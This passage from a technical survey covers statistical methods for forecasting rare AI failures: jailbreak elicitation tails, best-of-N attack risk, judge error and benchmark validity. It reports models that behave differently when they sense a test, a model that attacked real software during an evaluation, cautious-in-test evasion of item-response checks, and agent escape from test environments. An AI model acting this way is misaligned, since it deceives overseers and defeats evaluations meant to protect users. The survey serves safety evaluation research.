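| 1 in 10 million | 0.81 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 81 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

They used these penalties to compare Wu and Hilton's methods with a new one that applies multilevel splitting to the model's activations. The table shows the average penalty over the eight kinds of input.

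| Penalty | Layers | Better importance sampler | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | 1 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| α = 1.5 | 2 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| α = 1.5 | 4 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| α = 2 | 1 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| α = 2 | 2 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| α = 2 | 4 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

Splitting is best at α = 1.5 and QLD at α = 2. QLD tends to overestimate, which adds little to its loss when the loss mainly penalizes underestimates. Splitting is more accurate overall, but its estimates are sometimes far too low. The importance samplers led in Wu and Hilton's comparison but come last here because their estimates of zero are not corrected. Parulekar and Liu had also fixed an error in the QLD code, which improved QLD's results. The evaluator's choice of ε determines how heavily an estimate of zero is penalized, and therefore how far behind the importance samplers fall.

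The advantage of splitting at α = 1.5 is less certain than it looks in the table. For an output with a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four examples, so the "true" value has a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the outputs with the fewest examples, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently, although it kept its lead on rare outputs with more reliable true values. Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long to run. It samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, so its estimates can be wrong if real inputs produce extreme activations more often than the fitted distribution does.

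The factor p^(α−2) can change which report minimizes a forecaster's expected penalty when she is uncertain about the true probability. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be one in 10 million or one in 100,000. Without the factor, her best report is the average, about 5 in a million, whatever the value of α. With the factor and α = 1.5, her best report is one in a million, because the factor gives the case with the smaller probability ten times as much weight. Weighting outcomes by severity shifted the best report of a mean in a similar way. At α = 2 the factor is 1 and has no effect. An evaluator who wants uncertain forecasters to report their average should therefore use α = 2 or choose weights that don't depend on the true probability.

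All these penalties compare an estimate with the true probability. Researchers can compute that probability by brute force for the tiny models in a benchmark, but not for a deployed system. An auditor of a deployed system could use the log penalty, which needs only the outcomes. But if the true probability of failure is one in a million, 100,000 outcomes have a 90% chance of including no failure, and an estimate of 0 then scores better than the true value. The estimate of 0 scores worse only once a failure occurs, which takes a million outcomes on average.

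## 2025–2026: forecasting failures rarer than any in the test set

Importance sampling and splitting can measure a rare failure only if the auditor can produce some examples of it or something close to it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, describe a case where the auditor may have no such examples. One prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. The developer tests a million prompts, and users then send ten billion. The probability that the test includes none of the harmful prompts is (1 − 10⁻⁸)^1,000,000, or about 99%, but users send about a hundred of them. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also expect events that nobody saw during development to become prominent once a model is widely used.

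Suppose the developer can give each prompt a risk score that measures how close the system comes to failing on it. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is a quantile, with τ = 1 − 1/n, so it has a scoring function, unlike the worst possible severity. But with a million test prompts and n equal to a hundred million, the total quantile penalty is lowest at the highest score in the test set, however high scores go outside it. If two systems differ only on one prompt in a hundred million, their test results will be the same 99% of the time, and no analysis of those results can then tell the systems apart. A forecast for ten billion prompts therefore has to assume how scores are distributed above the highest one in the test.

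### A straight line through the ten highest scores

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed and tested such an assumption. A prompt that gets a safe answer on one try may still have a small probability p of getting a harmful one. They call p the prompt's *elicitation probability* and use it to give every prompt a risk score, even when the test contains no failures. The forecast then takes four steps.

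1. Find p for each test prompt and convert it to ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Sort the scores. The highest of 1,000 scores stands for about one prompt in 1,000, the second highest for one in 500, and so on.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, by least squares, between each score and the logarithm of its share.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts in deployment, and convert the score there back into a probability.

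A straight line on these scales means that the logarithm of p is divided by the same number whenever n grows tenfold. If the riskiest prompt in 100 has p = 10⁻¹⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁸, the exponent has halved, so the line gives 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 10,000 and 10⁻², or 1%, for the riskiest in 100,000.

Extreme value theory is the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which has an extreme value index of zero. For this shape, the logarithm of the share above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises.

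For their main test, they generated 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. To save compute, they defined p as the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which they could compute exactly with a single run of the model.

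They compared the line with a simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores and uses it to calculate the expected maximum. They also forecast the share of prompts whose p exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when every prompt gets one answer. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

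| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p in deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with p above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line did better on all three, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. The forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The threshold forecasts used the probability of a key word in the harmful answer, because the probability of the whole answer was usually too small to cross any threshold.

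A fixed answer is a crude proxy for harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many wordings. So in a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. Their forecasts of the highest p were off by 0.17 on average, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 0.5.

They also tried the method on ordinary use. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a health assistant, and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the normal distribution. On the questions that matter most, where no system prompt in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than the alternative,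 the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

An underestimate is usually the more dangerous error. Forecasts from the line were too low 34% of the time, and those from the normal distribution 72%. Jones and colleagues take both figures as signs of bias, because they expect an unbiased method to be too low half the time. The benchmark should instead be about 63%. Even a forecaster who knew the exact score that one prompt in n exceeds would be too low that often, because the chance that all n scores stay below that value is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%. A rate of 34% therefore means that the line tends to forecast too high.

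### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of input

Schwarzer and Niekum explain that tendency. They proved that the error in the forecast of the highest score splits into separate terms:

forecast − highest score in deployment = noise + curvature − missing kinds.

There is also a remainder, which is small when the tail is nearly straight.

The noise comes from the randomness of the ten highest test scores. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from a scale factor for how fast the scores rise as prompts get rarer. In most settings, its average is positive. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 score, but its average rarity on a logarithmic scale is about one in 1,780. This places the points at the top of the line too far to the left, so the line climbs too fast. Even if the tail is exactly straight, the average forecast for a deployment 100 times the size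 of the test equals the expected highest score in a deployment 460 times the size of the test. Schwarzer and Niekum show how to remove this average error by placing the points differently, but the random scatter remains.

The straight-line forecast is too high if the scores level off among rarer prompts, and too low if they climb faster and faster.

The last term can only make the forecast too low. Suppose the example with the halving exponents also includes a kind of prompt that occurs once in 20,000 and makes the system comply half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of these, in which case the developer still forecasts a highest p of 1% among 100,000 prompts. But a deployment of that size almost certainly includes some, so the actual highest p is 50%.

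A better curve doesn't fix this. The generalized Pareto distribution, a common alternative to the straight line, can follow a curved tail, but it is fitted to the same test scores, which contain no information about the missing kind. Adjusting new forecasts by the average error of earlier ones removes only errors that recur regularly, whereas the size of this error depends on which rare prompts happen to turn up.

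Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, using 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The risk score was the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast from 44 test prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Forecast accuracy did not consistently improve or worsen with model size.

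These figures come from very small tests and from the least favourable deployment size for each model. With thousands of test prompts, most of the other scores tried on WildChat, including reply length and a toxicity rating, gave forecasts that were too high. For a score much like the offensive-word probability, the average forecast for a deployment ten times as large as the test was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. A developer whose forecasts are too high at one size therefore can't assume they will be too high at another.

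### Training a model to match its forecast

No forecaster can infer a missing kind of input from the others, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large stand-in for deployment. They drew the line through the highest test scores, measured how far it missed the highest deployment scores, and adjusted the model to reduce the squared error. But a model can also become predictable by failing everywhere. When they trained with a fixed split and no safeguard, the forecasts improved but the highest failure probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore applies an adjustment only where it would lower a risk score.

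They tested it in two settings, built so that the small test set usually lacked the riskiest kind of input. In a password game, the 600-million-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B is told never to reveal a secret word, and about 0.3% of the prompts are much better than the rest at extracting it. In a gridworld, an agent has to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps. The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became on passwords and layouts not used in training.

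| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the forecast error | about 60 | 14 |
| Training only to reduce risk | below 6 | 15 |
| Correcting the forecasts, model unchanged | below 6 | 6 |
| Training on the forecast error, then correcting | about 75 | 52 |
| Training only to reduce risk, then correcting | below 6 | 26 |

In the password game, the typical error fell from a factor of about 57 to about 1.8. In the gridworld, the new training did no better than ordinary training until Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected the forecasts.

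Part of the gain is less useful than it looks. Training in the password game lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, to a level too small for an accurate forecast to be needed. It also brought the top scores closer together, which reduces the error without making the tail any straighter. In a further experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum limited both effects and kept the model close to its original behaviour. The squared error then fell by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, where the typical error fell by a factor of 1.8. An earlier attempt on the WildChat prompts had left models that answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks, and Schwarzer and Niekum don't count its results as evidence.

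A model that has learned to fail predictably on its training inputs may still fail unpredictably on others. The training works on kinds of input missing from the small test set only because the large training sets include them. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, the training sets would need hundreds of millions of scored prompts to include a few dangerous ones. Kinds of input that nobody has collected have no effect on training.

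Schwarzer and Niekum mostly accept this limit. They say they tested only on new sets of the same kinds as their training sets. In one experiment they drew the test prompts from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the riskier ones, and the squared error still fell about 59-fold. But the training sets had the same split, so the result covers only a change that the developer foresees. They also proved that overall similarity between test and deployment prompts offers no protection. If two in every N deployment prompts are of a much riskier kind, the usual measures of distance between the two distributions shrink towards zero as N grows, but the score that one prompt in N exceeds can still be higher by any fixed amount.

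Training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk, so Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking whether the model has merely adapted to the particular forecast or score. In the harder password game, forecasts from five methods not used in training improved by factors of 153 to 632. The risk score covers only the first word of a reply, so a model could have lowered it by leaking the password later. In 8,064 longer replies, the original four-billion-parameter model leaked the password 388 times, 170 of them only after the first word, and the trained model never did. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 2,700 on the trained model's average leak rate on the sampled prompts.

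### Many tries at the same prompts

Rare failures also appear when users repeat a request. The unbiased pass@k formula estimates the chance of at least one failure in k tries, but it requires at least k trials per prompt. An auditor with only 100 trials per prompt who wants an estimate for k = 1,000 therefore has to assume a distribution for the failure probabilities.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the failure probability θ varies across prompts according to a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with two parameters, α and β. A prompt gets through k tries without a failure with probability (1 − θ)^k. Averaged over the Beta distribution, this is

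Γ(α + β)·Γ(β + k) / (Γ(β)·Γ(α + β + k)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large k, it is close to a constant times k^(−α). The share of prompts without a failure therefore follows a power law, and α sets how fast it falls. If α is 0.5, four times as many tries halve it.

To find α and β, they count the failures in n trials of each prompt and choose the values that make those counts most probable. This works better than fitting the curve to the observed failure rates, because a prompt with no failures in 100 trials may still have a small positive θ. To estimate the share of prompts that would have no failure after k trials, they prefer to multiply the measured share after n trials by (n/k)^α. If 30% of prompts have no failure after 100 trials and α is 0.5, the estimate for 1,000 trials is 30% × √0.1, or about 9.5%.

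The test of the new method used 159 harmful requests and twelve combinations of model, prompting method and automated judge. From 100 trials per request, the method predicted the share of requests that would fail at least once in 1,000 tries. Its predictions differed from the measured share by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for the plug-in method, which treats a request with no failures in 100 trials as perfectly safe. In the new method's worst case, it predicted 82.5% and the plug-in method predicted 67.0%, while the measured share was 88.6%.

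The prediction depends on the shape of the Beta curve near zero, where the trials provide almost no information. A prompt that never fails and one that fails on average once in a million tries will both almost certainly show no failures in 100 trials. After a million tries, the second has a 63% chance of having failed at least once. Under a Beta distribution every prompt fails eventually, so if 5% of prompts in fact never fail, the predicted share that have failed at least once keeps rising towards 100% while the true share stops at 95%. Feng and colleagues give a confidence interval, but it reflects only the uncertainty in α, not the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape. They also warn that α and β may change with a different set of requests.

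### How far a held-out comparison reaches

In all these tests, the researchers forecast from a small sample and compare the forecast with a larger sample that they held back. The comparison can expose an error if the tail bends between the two sample sizes, or if a kind of input missing from the small sample is common enough to appear in the larger one. Feng and colleagues checked the range from 100 to 1,000 tries in this way. For the riskiest prompt, Jones and colleagues checked forecasts from at most 1,000 prompts against as many as 90,000.

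*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, rather than of one fixed answer as Jones and colleagues did. The team randomly split 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% of them to predict how likely the worst request in the rest was to exceed a given level of risk. The predictions were accurate, but the larger part may have added little new information. It was only 2.3 times as large as the smaller part, and because each original request had 25 rewordings, nearly all the originals had rewordings in both parts.

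A held-out comparison provides no evidence for or against the forecast beyond the size of the larger sample. A kind of prompt that occurs once in a hundred million has about a one in 1,100 chance of appearing among 90,000, so a system with this weakness and one without it would almost always pass the same check. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated deployments "could in principle be evaluation sets themselves". When forecasting the chance of at least one failure, they used up to 500,000 prompts, but they drew these repeatedly from the same 100,000, which adds no rarer prompts. They expect the line to hold for billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 100,000 to ten billion adds five orders of magnitude, and they tested at most three.

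They also suggest repeating the forecast while the system is in use, with real prompts added to the test set. After a hundred million real prompts, a forecast for ten billion only has to extrapolate by a factor of 100, and the developer can compare earlier forecasts with what happened. By then, however, any failures caused by those hundred million prompts have already occurred.

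## 2026: when test data do not determine the metric

A large enough sample would eventually include a rare kind of input that a smaller one misses. But more data of the same kind doesn't help if a model behaves differently in tests than in deployment, or if the judge that labels its answers makes mistakes at an unknown rate. The data then cannot identify the failure rate in deployment, just as people's choices could not identify average utility. A benchmark can also accurately measure a model's performance on the benchmark's questions but provide little information about the harm people want to prevent.

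### Models that behave differently in tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that good behaviour in tests can't verify that a model is aligned. In his terms, a *hypothesis* is a complete account of how a model would act in every possible interaction. It is *verifiable* under a test if no other hypothesis gives the same distribution of results. A model is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on a signal, such as the style of the instructions, that carries information about whether it is being tested. His theorem has three assumptions.

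1. The test covers only a finite set of interactions.
2. Under some hypotheses, the model's behaviour depends on the signal.
3. Two different hypotheses agree on every interaction in the test but disagree elsewhere.

According to the theorem, the test can't distinguish these two hypotheses, no matter how many times the tester repeats it. The probability of any test record depends on the tester's inputs, the signal and the model's responses. These have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, so every record is equally likely under both.

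The theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from its third assumption. If two hypotheses agree on everything the test measures, its results can't distinguish them, whether or not the model is evaluation-aware. The theorem therefore matters only if such pairs are plausible, and Santos-Grueiro gives two examples.

One example is a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always mark the safe path, but in deployment they are missing half the time. In 100,000 test episodes, a robust agent failed 0.009% of the time, and an agent that takes risky shortcuts when it sees few guardrails failed 0.008% of the time. In deployment, the robust agent failed in 0.024% of episodes and the other agent in 48.4%.

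The other is a small Llama model that Santos-Grueiro trained to output "refuse" after one system prompt, which stood for a test, and "comply" after another, which stood for deployment. It did so on every new request. When he reworded the system prompts, it answered "refuse" 458 times out of 1,440 when the wording implied a test and 501 out of 1,440 when it implied deployment. It answered "comply" once, and most of its other outputs contained neither label. The model had learned to react to particular words rather than to the idea of a test. Because he trained it to switch, the experiment shows that such models can exist but not how often ordinary training produces them.

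Estimating a safety metric also doesn't require verifying a whole hypothesis. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters can estimate a party's support although it leaves out almost everyone. Similarly, a random sample of real sessions gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, even though it covers a tiny fraction of possible interactions. The theorem is a problem for that estimate only if the test sessions differ from real ones in a way that affects the model's behaviour.

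The theorem also doesn't rule out learning from other evidence. An auditor who watched the shortcut-taking agent in deployment would have a 96% chance of seeing a failure within five episodes. She could also remove the guardrails from some of the test layouts. Santos-Grueiro suggests looking at a model's internal workings.

Models often suspect that they are being tested. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Auditors can't solve this by discarding the transcripts in which a model voices suspicion, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, cites tests in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but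 disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

How often a model suspects it is being tested doesn't show how much that suspicion changes its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge with access to readings of the model's internal states linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

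Suspicion of being tested can also accompany worse behaviour. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during an AISI test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation is simulated. Their recommendation is compatible with the theorem, which limits what an auditor can infer from good behaviour.

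### How far the two failure rates can differ

An auditor can still use test results to bound the failure rate in deployment if she knows an upper bound on how much deployment differs from the test. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Failure is an event, so if the outcome distributions in the test and in deployment are at most δ apart, the two failure rates differ by at most δ.

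Similar bounds hold for some other metrics. If harm scores run from 0 to 10, the mean harm changes by at most 10δ and the expected shortfall by at most 10δ/(1 − τ). With δ = 1% and τ = 0.9, these bounds are 0.1 and 1. If harm has no upper limit, neither metric has such a bound.

To see what δ means in practice, suppose someone has to guess whether a session comes from the test or from deployment, with half the sessions coming from each. If the best possible guesser, who sees everything the model sees, is right 60% of the time, the inputs are 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 apart. A model's replies can't differ more between the two settings than its inputs do, so the rates of harmful replies differ by at most 20 percentage points. Santos-Grueiro derives a related bound, √(2I), where I is the information that the signal carries about the setting. For a signal that is right 60% of the time, I is about 0.02,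 so this bound is also about 0.2.

This bound is too loose for rare failures. It guarantees that the two rates are within 0.1 percentage points of each other only if even the best guesser is right at most 50.05% of the time. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by only 0.034 percentage points, but the observed rate was about 20 times the forecast. The auditor also can't determine δ from test data alone. If she has deployment sessions too, she can train a classifier to distinguish them from test sessions, but its success gives only a lower bound on the distance between the inputs, because a better classifier might exist.

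### Mistakes by the judge

Most evaluations of language models rely on an automated judge to decide which answers are failures. Its *sensitivity*, s, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity*, c, is the share of harmless answers that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, the judge flags a share

q = s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p).

Suppose p is 0.1%, s is 90% and c is 99%. The judge then flags 0.09% of answers correctly and 0.999% wrongly, or about 1.1% in total. The reported rate is about eleven times the true one, and 92% of the flags are false alarms.

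If the auditor knows s and c, she can solve the equation for p:

p = (q + c − 1)/(s + c − 1).

In this example, the formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/0.89, or 0.1%. Because the formula is linear in q, replacing q with the observed share of flagged answers gives an unbiased estimate of p. She can also score and check reports of p by replacing each label with its corrected value, which is 0.99/0.89 for a flagged answer and −0.01/0.89 for an unflagged one. The correction increases random error, so with this judge she needs almost 14 times as many answers as with perfect labels to get the same precision.

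If she doesn't know s and c, p is not identified. All the rows in this table produce the same share of flagged answers.

| True failure rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 98.911% | 1.089% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 1.089% |
| 1.089% | 100% | 100% | 1.089% |

Unlimited labels from this judge would determine the last column but not the first. Partial knowledge of the judge's accuracy narrows the range of possible true rates. If the auditor knows only that the sensitivity is at least 80% and the specificity at least 99%, the true rate lies between 0.09% and 1.36%.

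Measuring the judge's errors precisely enough is hard when failures are rare. Yu and colleagues compared an automated judge with an expert on 30 items for their trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health and found 77% exact agreement. A judge that made no false alarms on 30 harmless answers could still have a false alarm rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence. To estimate a specificity of about 99% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, an auditor would need about a million correctly labeled harmless answers.

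It takes less work to have people check the answers that the judge flags. In the example, they would confirm about one flag in 12, which shows that at least 0.09% of all answers are failures. The auditor also needs a random sample of unflagged answers to find failures the judge missed. If people find none in 3,000, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate among unflagged answers. The total rate is then between 0.09% and about 0.19%, ignoring sampling error in the 0.09%.

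Using the same judge throughout doesn't remove the problem. OpenAI ran the same graders on simulated and real conversations, so its comparison tested forecasts of how often the graders would flag a reply. A forecast can match that rate even if many of the flags are wrong. Comparisons between models can also go wrong if one model's style causes the judge to flag more of its acceptable answers. Suppose one model fails in 0.2% of answers and another in 0.1%, and the judge's specificity is 99.5% for the first and 99% for the second. With a sensitivity of 90% for both, the judge flags 0.7% of the first model's answers and 1.1% of the second's, so the model that fails more often looks safer.

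### What benchmark scores stand for

Even with perfect labels and no evaluation awareness, a benchmark would measure only how a model handles its questions. Whether that is a good guide to safety is a question of *construct validity*, psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only known risks in predetermined ways, while only two tested for entirely unforeseen ones. Most benchmarks (143) used isolated single-turn exchanges, and 186 used a fixed dataset. Only 72 included a statement of which risks they left out, and 79 used definitions based on an established framework or standard. Of the 36 that distinguished levels of severity, 14 included a principled reason for their levels. The team treats these counts as indicative because it classified the benchmarks by hand.

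Benchmark scores can be misleading because they don't account for how often users make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of each kind of request that a model answers by how common that kind is in real conversations. The table shows their formula applied to Claude 3 Haiku.

| Category | Refusal rate on benchmark | Share of real queries | Answered requests per 100,000 queries |
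|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

(Yu and colleagues print different values for the last two categories, but those values don't follow from the formula.) Refusal rates between 81% and 98% correspond to an 800-fold range in answered requests. But the calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark prompts, and it doesn't measure how much harm each answer causes.

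Estimating harm takes more assumptions. Yu and colleagues also estimate what a medium-sized platform might owe in copyright damages each year. They multiply a benchmark failure rate of 0.6% by the share of relevant queries (1%), the chance that a failure leads to enforcement (0.2%), 3.6 million queries and average damages of about $32,000. The result is roughly $10,000. Only the failure rate comes from the benchmark, and a tenfold error in any other factor would change the result tenfold.

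*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. One such test tells the model that it is a babysitter and asks it to choose between keeping the child safe and exposing it to something lethal. An evaluator who draws conclusions about agents from such answers has to assume that they carry over to the many situations an agent might meet, and to a model equipped with tools, memory and instructions for acting over many steps. An agent receives long streams of emails and files instead of a short description that highlights the moral issue. It also composes its own actions instead of choosing from a list, and reacts to their results.

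Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents. In another study they cite, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. Some of their evidence concerns ability rather than safety. For example, a method of structured reasoning raised success on a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%. They call their case preliminary and the question open. Even if models cause more harm as agents than their questionnaire answers suggest, the questionnaires might still rank them correctly. Researchers could check this by testing the same models both with questionnaires and as agents, then comparing the rankings.

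### Measuring a hidden trait

Psychologists who study tests have long faced the problem that a score is only indirect evidence of a trait. *Item response theory* deals with it by estimating the trait and the properties of each question together. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. In their model, the probability that a language model gives the safe answer is

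σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The trait θ belongs to the language model, while b is the question's difficulty and a its *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates models. A model whose θ is one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time if a is 2 but 62% if a is 0.5.

The answers alone don't identify θ. Adding 1 to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every θ and b while halving every a. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fix the scale by assuming that θ has a standard normal distribution. A θ of 1 therefore shows where a model stands relative to the others in the study, but is not by itself a measure of how safe the model is.

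The team estimated a separate θ for each benchmark and looked for common patterns among the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models. Three factors, which the team called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. An average over benchmarks can therefore count one tendency twice or cancel it out, and refusing more of everything can raise a model's average.

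The team acknowledges that the factor names should be interpreted with caution. For example, Do-Not-Answer tests refusals but belongs to the truthfulness factor. The two benchmarks in the contextual harm factor are also the only two that the team scored by string matching, so their similarity may partly reflect the scoring method.

The approach can greatly shorten tests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) estimated the full score on several benchmarks from only about ten questions, choosing each according to the model's earlier answers. It reduced the number of questions about a hundredfold on benchmarks whose questions vary greatly in how well they distinguish between models, and by less on others. But as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say, a short test that reproduces a benchmark score doesn't show that the score predicts safety in deployment.

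Item response theory can also reveal some behaviour that depends on the test. If a model passes hard questions but fails easy ones, its answers are improbable for any value of θ. On only some questions, the team told models that they were in an evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. With a false alarm rate of 10%, a check for improbable patterns caught 90% to 97% of these cases. When the models were cautious on every question, it caught only 35%, because they looked like ordinary models with a higher θ. Comparing θ with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84% of these cases. That comparison fails if the model was equally cautious in the earlier test, the situation Santos-Grueiro's theorem describes. The team didn't try the checks on models trained to evade them.

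### Events that happen at most once

A catastrophe that can happen only once has no long-run rate to compare with a forecast. Suppose a developer gives its next model a 1% chance of causing such a catastrophe, and a critic gives it a 10% chance. Both forecasts can be scored with the usual log penalty.

| | Developer (1%) | Critic (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty if nothing happens | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Penalty if the catastrophe happens | 4.61 | 2.30 |

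If nothing happens, the developer scores better, but that outcome had a probability of 99% under the developer's forecast and 90% under the other, so it favours the developer by a factor of only 1.1.

Betting leads to the same conclusion. A fair ticket against the critic's 10% pays 1/0.9, or 1.11 times the stake, if no catastrophe occurs, so it cannot raise the bettor's capital to 20 times its starting value. A ticket against the developer's 1% would pay 100 times the stake, but only after a catastrophe. One event can refute a forecast at the 5% level only if the forecast gave the actual outcome a probability of 5% or less, so no outcome can refute a forecast between 5% and 95%.

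An auditor can instead examine a forecaster's record on many different events. If the critic gives a 10% chance to each of 29 independent events and none of them happens, the forecasts imply a 4.7% chance of that result, so the auditor can reject the claim that all 29 were right. But the critic's judgement on those events may be a poor guide to their judgement on a catastrophe unlike any of them. A record also can't include a catastrophe that leaves nobody to score it, so a forecaster who always gives such an event zero probability will have a perfect score on it at every check.

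The developer can also split the catastrophe into steps, some of which happen often enough to measure. For example, it might estimate how often an agent tries to leave its test environment and how often those attempts succeed. Observed outcomes can show that these estimates are wrong. The probability that an escape then leads to catastrophe remains a judgement, and the overall probability is proportional to it.
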